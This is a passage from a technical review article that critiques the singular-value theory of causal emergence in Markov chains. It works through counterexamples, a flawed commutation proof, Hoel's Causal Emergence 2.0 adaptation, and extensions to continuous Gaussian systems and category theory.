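The formula compares the original chain with a matrix that isn't a chain. Discarding small singular values leaves an $N$-by-$N$ matrix of lower rank, but dividing by $r_\epsilon$ treats it as if it had only $r_\epsilon$ states. In *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, Liu and Zhang note that the truncated matrix can have negative entries and rows that don't add up to 1. They still take the spectrum as a guarantee that some grouping has a positive gain. But this guarantee adds little when the gain is in γ, since merging all states into one always gives a γ of 1.

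Zhang's group also offers a logarithmic version that resembles efficiency. It divides the logarithm of the sum of the retained singular values by $\log r_\epsilon$, instead of averaging the values. In the six-node network this gives 1.45 for the coarse description, again above the ceiling of 1 for any real chain. This version is undefined when only one singular value is retained.

According to the supplement, ΔΓ is at most $N-1$. The exact maximum is lower. The squares of the retained singular values add up to at most $N$, so their average is at most $\sqrt{N/r_\epsilon}$, and the average of all $N$ is at least $r_\epsilon/N$ times as large. Together these give

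$$\Delta\Gamma\le\Big(1-\frac{r_\epsilon}{N}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{N}{r_\epsilon}}\le\frac{N-1}{\sqrt N}.$$

A chain in which every state goes to state 1 has the highest possible degree of emergence for its size, yet its EI is zero under every grouping.

In the community network, merging the communities raises γ from 0.13 to 0.67. ΔΓ is a fair estimate of this gain, at 0.56 compared with the actual 0.54, but it is not always an upper bound on the gain.

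### Noise and a ring

Zhang's group claims that its framework is equivalent to maximizing EI. Two four-state chains that one can check by hand show otherwise.

In the first, every entry of $P$ is 1/4, so all four states are equally likely to come next. The singular values are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and ΔΓ is 0.75, which is 1.5 times the value for Hoel's four-state chain. But the rows are identical and stay identical however the states are grouped, so EI is zero at every scale and grouping cannot increase causal strength. The only merger that raises γ by 0.75 puts all four states into one, which leaves no dynamics to describe.

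The second chain is a ring:

$$P=\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\0&1&1&0\\0&0&1&1\\1&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Each state stays put or steps on to the next with equal probability. Rows 1 and 3 have the same sum as rows 2 and 4, so the rank is 3. The singular values are 1, 0.71, 0.71 and 0, and ΔΓ is 0.20. By the group's definition this is clear causal emergence. Yet under Hoel's uniform averaging, every grouping lowers both EI and efficiency:

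| Grouping | EI (bits) | Efficiency | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four kept apart | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| {1, 2}, {3}, {4} | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| {1, 3}, {2}, {4} | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| {1, 2}, {3, 4} | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| {1, 2, 3}, {4} | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.69 |
| {1, 3}, {2, 4} | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

The other groupings are rotations of these, except for the merger of all four states. Merging two neighbouring pairs raises γ by 0.15 but reduces EI by four fifths, so the two criteria give opposite results for this merger.

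The ring has a redundant row in the sense of linear algebra, but no two of its states are interchangeable. Its four rows also cannot be written as mixtures of three pathways, each with its own probability distribution over next states. A state that uses a pathway must be able to reach every next state the pathway allows. Any two rows of the ring overlap in at most one column, so each pathway can account for at most two of the eight non-zero entries, and covering all eight takes four pathways. Recovering the fourth row from the other three requires subtraction, and a random choice between pathways cannot subtract probabilities.

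Research on compressing Markov chains distinguishes low rank from lumpability. *Estimation of Markov Chain via Rank-Constrained Likelihood* (2018) treats state aggregation as a special kind of low-rank structure, and notes that lumpability is a weaker condition that doesn't imply low rank. *Spectral State Compression of Markov Processes* (2018) gives an example of a lumpable chain that is not exactly low-rank. The chain above in which three states stay put half the time is another example. The ring, by contrast, has low rank, but this doesn't reveal a useful merger.

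Zhang's group qualifies the equivalence. In the supplement, they claim that a coarse-graining that maximizes EI must approximately align with the leading singular vectors, those with the largest singular values. They represent each group of states as a vector with equal entries for its members and zeros elsewhere. They then approximate the coarse matrix by a symmetric product and find that a lower bound on its Γ grows as these vectors align with the leading singular vectors. In the last step, they assume that EI grows with Γ.

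Zhang's team calls the condition approximate because each state belongs wholly to one group, while singular vectors can have any entries. The derivation also treats $\phi\phi^T$, the product of the normalized grouping matrix with its transpose, as the identity, which is false whenever there are fewer groups than states. The alignment is better treated as a heuristic. Even an exact necessary condition would not establish equivalence, since a grouping could satisfy it without raising EI.

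Numerical tests support this connection, but the test cases were easy. On 50-node networks with five communities, the highest-efficiency groupings the researchers' search found mostly had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 1 with the leading singular vectors, and near 0 with the last ones. (A cosine similarity of 1 means that two vectors point the same way.) But the researchers linked every pair of nodes within a community and none across communities, so each network was already split into five separate pieces.

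### From singular values to groups

ΔΓ gives no coarse description, so the group adds an optional procedure for finding one. It has five steps:

1. Factor the matrix as $P=U\Sigma V^T$, where Σ holds the singular values and the columns of $U$ and $V$ are the corresponding directions.
2. Choose ε and count the $r$ singular values above it.
3. Multiply $P$ by the first $r$ columns of $V$. This replaces each row of $N$ probabilities with $r$ coordinates along the leading directions.
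4. Sort these points into $r$ groups with K-means, a standard algorithm that looks for groups whose members lie close to a common centre.
5. Add up the long-run flows of probability between groups, $\mu_iP_{ij}$, where $\mu$ is the stationary distribution. Then rescale each row of the result to add up to 1.

In Hoel's four-state chain, the first three rows map to the same point and the fourth to another, so K-means finds the right groups at once. On two of Hoel's networks, the procedure finds coarse chains with a higher EI than Hoel's team reported (1.91 bits versus 1.84, and 3.17 versus 3.00). Hoel merged whole nodes, while the procedure can merge any states. These results are good evidence that singular vectors can replace an exhaustive search when many rows are alike.

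The ring is a case where they aren't. With ε at zero, the procedure requires three groups, but the four rows give four separate points. K-means has to merge one of four equally good pairs of neighbours, so the grouping depends on where the algorithm starts. EI falls to 0.62 bits whichever pair is merged.

Step 5 departs from Hoel's rule because it weights each member of a group by how often the system visits it. *A robust spectral method for finding lumpings and meta stable states* (2008) gives a practical reason for such weights, which is that the resulting coarse matrix matches what one would estimate by observing the groups in a stationary record of the system. However, the coarse matrix now depends on long-run frequencies, which Hoel's uniform interventions were meant to exclude.

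The weights can also be undefined. Zhang's group assumes that the chain can get from any state to any other, but in Eberhardt and Lee's matrix it can't leave state 3. States 1 and 2 therefore have a long-run weight of zero, and combining them leaves no flow to rescale.

### Why the grouping does not always commute

Zhang's group chose stationary weights partly to answer Eberhardt and Lee's objection that coarse-graining and running the chain don't commute. According to Proposition 5 of the supplement, the procedure satisfies

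$$P\Phi=\Phi P'$$

for any grouping, where Φ is the table that assigns states to groups and $P'$ is the coarse matrix. On the left, row $i$ lists the total probabilities of moving from state $i$ into each group. On the right, it is the row of $P'$ for the group that contains $i$. The equation therefore requires all members of a group to have the same total probabilities, which is exactly lumpability. *Inference of higher order substitution dynamics by Markov chain lumping* (2008) uses the same criterion and adds that in practice no grouping ever meets it exactly. If Proposition 5 were true, every grouping of every chain would meet it.

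Eberhardt and Lee's matrix shows why that is impossible. Merging states 1 and 2 gives the highest EI, 0.68 bits compared with 0.66 for the detailed chain. But state 1 moves into the group {1, 2} with probability 0.9, and state 2 does so with probability 0.8. The coarse matrix has only one row for the group, so no choice of weights can make a single entry equal both numbers. The supplement uses this same calculation to show that Hoel's choice of grouping is unreasonable, but a few pages later it gives a proof that any grouping will work.

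The problem also occurs without the trap. If the third row becomes (0.1, 0, 0.9), the chain can reach every state from every other, and its stationary distribution is (4/17, 3/17, 10/17). The procedure's formula then gives a probability of 6/7, about 0.857, of staying in the group {1, 2}. This is the correct long-run average for the group, but it is wrong for both state 1 and state 2.

The proof contains an invalid cancellation that uses an inverse of $\Phi^T$. With fewer groups than states, $\Phi^T$ isn't square and has no such inverse. The procedure does preserve the stationary distribution and the long-run total flow between groups. In the altered example, the coarse chain spends 7/17 of its time in {1, 2}, just as the detailed chain does. But a forecast that starts from any other distribution can be wrong after one step, so Eberhardt and Lee's objection stands for groupings that aren't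 lumpable.

ΔΓ itself avoids the objection because it involves no grouping. Zhang's group counts this as an advantage, but also lists the resulting abstractness first among the theory's weaknesses. Without a coarse description, ΔΓ doesn't capture the usual idea of emergence, that a whole is more than the sum of its parts.

A second weakness is that the theory works with the states of the whole system instead of its variables. Scientists usually want to know which genes or neurons belong together, but a group of joint states need not correspond to any group of parts. The number of states also doubles with each added on-off variable, so twenty variables have about a million joint states and a transition matrix with about $10^{12}$ entries.

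The group's third concern is that $P$ is hard to estimate from data. Sampling error especially matters here because the theory relies on small singular values. The transition matrix for pure noise on 100 states has only one non-zero singular value, but random matrix theory predicts that estimating it from 100 visits to each state produces spurious ones of up to about 0.2, as large as the threshold in the noisy Boolean test. Methods such as the one in *Estimation of Markov Chain via Rank-Constrained Likelihood* limit the rank during estimation, which suppresses the spurious values but requires choosing the rank beforehand.

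## How Hoel and others received and extended the theory

Hoel adopted the singular-value method in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, the April 2025 paper that replaced his first theory. He describes it as a precise way to estimate how much EI a system could gain at a coarser scale, without searching through the groupings. He then adapts it to his new theory, which measures something other than a gain in EI.

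### What Causal Emergence 2.0 changes

Hoel's new theory scores many groupings instead of looking for the one with the highest EI. A grouping's score is its average sufficiency plus its average necessity, minus 1, so a permutation matrix scores 1 and pure noise scores 0. Hoel follows a path of increasingly coarse groupings, from the detailed states to the grouping with the highest score, and credits each grouping with the change in score since the previous step. The degree of emergence is the total gain along the path. In one eight-state chain, four states have identical rows, and merging them step by step raises the score from 0.66 to 1.

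That example uses a second version of the score, which replaces sufficiency and necessity with determinism and degeneracy. This version equals efficiency, so a coarse description no longer scores lower just because it has fewer states.

Hoel also uses the entropy of the gains to measure how evenly they are spread along the path, and calls the result emergent complexity. He compares two eight-state systems that each form two groups of four. The complexity is 1.67 bits in the system where the members of each group are interchangeable. It is 2.07 bits in the system where one member of each group behaves differently from the rest, because intermediate groupings contribute more.

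The new theory answers part of Eberhardt and Lee's criticism because Hoel discards any grouping whose coarse chain diverges from the detailed one within five steps. This removes groupings that aren't lumpable.

### Dropping the largest singular value

Hoel makes two changes to the singular-value method. He leaves out $\sigma_1$, which is at least 1 in every chain, even one that is pure noise, and averages the other $N-1$ singular values to get $\gamma^*$. He then estimates the degree of emergence as $\sigma_2-\gamma^*$, which needs no threshold.

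Leaving out $\sigma_1$ fixes two of the odd results in the previous section. Pure noise and a chain that always goes to state 1 both have a large ΔΓ but only one non-zero singular value, so $\sigma_2-\gamma^*$ is zero for both, as it should be when the present state gives no information about the next.

Hoel's main test is a chain of eight states in two groups of four, where each state moves with equal probability to any of the four members of its own group. Every row of the transition matrix has four entries of 1/4, and the average row has eight entries of 1/8, so EI is $\log_2 2=1$ bit. Merging each group into a single state gives a two-state chain that never leaves its starting state, and its EI is also 1 bit. No other grouping has a higher EI, so there is no causal emergence under the first theory.

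The second theory finds a lot of causal emergence. A transition has a sufficiency of 1/4. If the chain starts in one of the other seven states at random, it reaches the same next state with probability 3/28, so the necessity is 25/28 and the score is 1/7. The merged chain scores 1, a gain of 6/7. The singular values are 1, 1 and six zeros, so γ* is 1/7 and $\sigma_2-\gamma^*$ is also 6/7. ΔΓ is 0.75.

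Aaronson's complaint about normalization applies to this example too. The groups are equal in size, so uniform weights on the two macro-states match the weights inherited from the detailed states, and both descriptions carry 1 bit. In the entropy version of the score, the whole gain from 1/3 to 1 comes from dividing that bit by $\log_2 2$ instead of $\log_2 8$. Hoel is right that this emergence occurs without changing the weights, but it depends on measuring information relative to the number of states.

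### Is ΔΓ unstable?

Hoel next makes each state more likely to stay where it is and less likely to move to the other members of its group. If he shifts a tenth of each transition probability to staying, each state stays where it is with probability 0.325 and moves to each of the other three members with probability 0.225. The six singular values that were zero all become 0.1.

| Share moved | Six smaller singular values | ΔΓ, ε = 0.01 | ΔΓ, ε = 0.2 | σ₂ − γ* | Gain in sufficiency plus necessity |
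|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.675 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Hoel plots ΔΓ with a low ε and calls the measure mathematically unstable because it falls to zero as soon as any probability changes. He attributes this to ΔΓ being an approximation of EI gains, which are also absent here. But ΔΓ starts at 0.75 in a chain where no grouping raises EI, so it wasn't approximating EI gains even before the probabilities changed.

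*Dynamical Reversibility and A New Theory of Causal Emergence based on SVD* implicitly answers the charge of instability with its rule for placing ε at the visible gap in the singular values. After a shift of a tenth, the singular values are 1, 1 and six values of 0.1, so the rule would not put ε at 0.01. With ε anywhere in the gap, ΔΓ is exactly seven eighths of $\sigma_2-\gamma^*$ throughout the experiment, so the two measures decrease together.

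This answer works well for small shifts. It gets weaker as the six values approach 1, because the gap closes and the choice of ε becomes arbitrary again. It also does not help with clear emergence, which fixes ε at zero and drops from 0.75 to 0 after the slightest shift because the rank jumps.

### Where Hoel's estimate fails

The exact match at 6/7 is less general than it looks. When every column of $P$ adds up to 1, a short calculation (not in Hoel's paper) shows that

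$$\text{sufficiency}+\text{necessity}-1=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=2}^{N}\sigma_i^2 .$$

γ* averages the same singular values without squaring them. The two averages agree only if each value is 0 or 1, which is the case at both ends of Hoel's experiment. In between, γ* is too high and the estimated gain is too low.

Shared successors cause a larger error in the other direction, making the estimate too high. Suppose the first four states of the block chain all go to state 1 and the other four all go to state 5. The singular values are then 2, 2 and six zeros, and the estimate $\sigma_2-\gamma^*$ is 1.71. The actual gain from merging the groups is 0.43, and no gain can exceed 1. For the six-node Boolean network in the previous section, the estimate is 2.76. Dropping $\sigma_1$ removes the excess only when all of it is in $\sigma_1$.

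The ring from the previous section also remains a problem, because its estimated emergence is 0.24 but no grouping raises either version of Hoel's score.

There is a more basic limit on what singular values can reveal. They don't change when one swaps columns of the matrix, but the effect of a grouping does. Compare these two chains:

$$\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&1\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1&0\\1&0&1&0\\0&1&0&1\\0&1&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

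The second chain is the first with the middle columns of its transition matrix swapped. Both have singular values 1, 1, 0 and 0, a ΔΓ of 0.5 and a $\sigma_2-\gamma^*$ of 0.67. In the first chain, merging states 1 and 2 and merging states 3 and 4 raises efficiency from 0.5 to 1. In the second, the same merger gives a chain that moves to either state with equal probability, so its EI is zero, and no other grouping has an efficiency above 0.42. A formula that uses only the singular values can't distinguish these chains, so it can't fully replace examining the groupings.

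Hoel also uses the singular values to look for intermediate scales. He subtracts γ* from each one after the first and treats any positive result as the contribution of a scale. This gives one positive value (0.61) for the system with interchangeable group members and three (0.489, 0.06 and 0.06) for the system with distinguishable members. These results agree with his path analysis of both systems. He calls the method a promising heuristic and presents it as only one possible adaptation.

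A version of the new theory appeared in the journal Patterns in January 2026 as *Quantifying emergent complexity*.

### From one path to all groupings

The 2025 theory had an obvious weakness: it required choosing a path, and many paths lead from the detailed states to a coarse description. In *Engineering Emergence*, Jansma and Hoel (2025) addressed this by scoring every grouping of the states and keeping only those that improved on the best-scoring finer grouping leading to them. In a five-state example, this left 5 of the 52 groupings.

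For larger systems, Jansma and Hoel sample paths with a greedy algorithm instead of using singular values. They ran it on networks of 40 states. They note that determinism and degeneracy are closely related to dynamical reversibility, but think that methods based on reversibility "will likely need to be expanded" to match the new theory. One reason, based on their results, is that several groupings with the same number of states can contribute separately, and a list of singular values doesn't show which states belong to which grouping.

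They also dropped the check that a coarse chain reproduces the detailed dynamics, reporting without showing the data that this made no significant difference to their results. Omitting the check can make a big difference. In the altered four-state chain from the first section, merging the first three states raises efficiency from 0.37 to 0.89, but that grouping isn't lumpable, and the best lumpable grouping reaches only 0.50.

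### Continuous systems with Gaussian noise

Most of the other follow-up work comes from Zhang's group, so it develops the theory without testing it independently. The largest extension is by Liu and colleagues, who apply the theory to systems with continuous variables, which have no finite transition matrix. The next state of such a system is $Ax+a_0$ plus Gaussian noise with covariance matrix $C$, where $x$ is a list of $n$ variables and $A$ is a matrix of coefficients.

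Liu's team treats the probability density of the next state as a matrix with infinitely many rows. The product $PP^T$ then becomes a function of two starting points, which measures how much their distributions over next states overlap. This function depends only on the difference between the starting points, so a Fourier transform gives its spectrum. The singular values form a continuous curve, and integrating the curve gives

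$$\Gamma=(2\pi)^{n/2}\,\mathrm{pdet}(A^TC^{-1}A)^{1/4}\,\det(C^{-1})^{1/4},$$

where pdet is the product of the non-zero singular values. $C^{-1}$ is large when the present predicts the future precisely, and $A^TC^{-1}A$ is large when the present pins down the past. To measure emergence, the team takes the logarithms of both matrices' singular values and compares the average over the retained dimensions with the average over all $n$.

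They tried this on three systems:

- Two growing populations, plus two variables that copy them. Two of the four dimensions are redundant and ΔΓ is 0.40. After the team perturbed the coefficients so that the copies were no longer exact, it was 0.42 with ε at 2.
- A discretized Brownian motion with eight variables, in which predicting forwards and inferring backwards favour different dimensions. No linear coarse-graining can keep all the dimensions that the formula retains. The one the team constructed achieves 0.49 of a theoretical 0.52.
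- A simulated epidemic, again with duplicated variables and added noise. A neural network learned the dynamics from the data, and the method found two main dimensions and a ΔΓ of 0.87. The resulting coarse-graining resembled one from the group's earlier method, which trains a network to maximize EI.

The team built the redundancy into the first and third systems, so these tests show that the method can recover known redundancy. The Brownian example is more informative because it compares the theoretical value with the result of an actual coarse-graining.

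The value given by the formula for clear emergence depends on the units of measurement, a problem that doesn't show up in these tests. If the four populations are recorded in units a tenth as large, so that every number is ten times bigger, ΔΓ changes from 0.40 to −0.17, although the system is the same. The formula also handles near-copies badly. If each copy also depends on its own previous value with a coefficient of 0.01, ΔΓ is 1.35, and with a coefficient of 0.001 it is 1.93. It keeps growing as the copies become more exact, then falls back to 0.40 when they are perfect. This happens because the logarithm of a tiny singular value is a large negative number, while the formula leaves out a singular value of zero.

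Liu's team lists other limitations. Non-linear systems require a local linear approximation, which fails where the slope is zero or infinite. For systems in continuous time, the result depends heavily on the chosen time step. When a neural network has to learn the dynamics, its errors carry over into the estimate of emergence.

### A general scheme for emergence

In November 2026, Liu and Zhang placed the singular-value theory inside a much broader definition of emergence. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* uses category theory, which studies objects through the arrows between them. A description of a system is a category, and a coarse-graining is a functor, a map between categories that preserves how arrows combine. Emergence occurs when a permitted coarse-graining improves a chosen attribute and does more than rename things. The attribute can be EI, average reversibility, or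 something without dynamics, such as the symmetry of a polygon.

The singular-value theory only partly fits this scheme, because the definition requires a coarse-graining and ΔΓ does not provide one. Liu and Zhang obtain one using the clustering procedure from the original article.

The scheme also changes the theory's philosophical emphasis by making emergence depend on the observer, who has to choose the coarse-graining and the attribute. The original article had called ΔΓ objective. Once those choices are fixed, the answer can be calculated. Liu and Zhang warn that without independent reasons for the choices, the definition may only restate that a preferred description does better on a preferred measure. They also note that collapsing a system can improve a statistic while destroying what matters, so the rules for permitted coarse-grainings have to exclude such cases. For example, merging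 all states into one always gives a γ of 1.

Zhang's group has continued to work on EI. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (Yang, Wang and Zhang, 2026) splits EI into the parts that individual variables contribute and the part that they contribute only jointly. For example, if an output is on when exactly one of two inputs is on, and off otherwise, neither input alone carries any information about it, but together they carry 1 bit, all of it joint. The method deals with variables instead of states of the whole system, an approach the singular-value article had called more practical.

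### The Swarma reading group and a remark on intelligent agents

In the original article, Zhang's group thanks the members of the Causal Emergence Reading Group, which Swarma Research organizes, and of a Swarma–Kaifeng workshop. In the discussion section, the researchers also interpret the theory more broadly. An intelligent agent that observes a complex system has to simplify it, and uses the simplified dynamics as its internal model. On this view, the agent looks for a model that is as reversible as possible and accepts the loss of information from coarse-graining. Zhang's group proposes no formula for that trade-off, and none of its experiments involves an agent, so this interpretation is untested.
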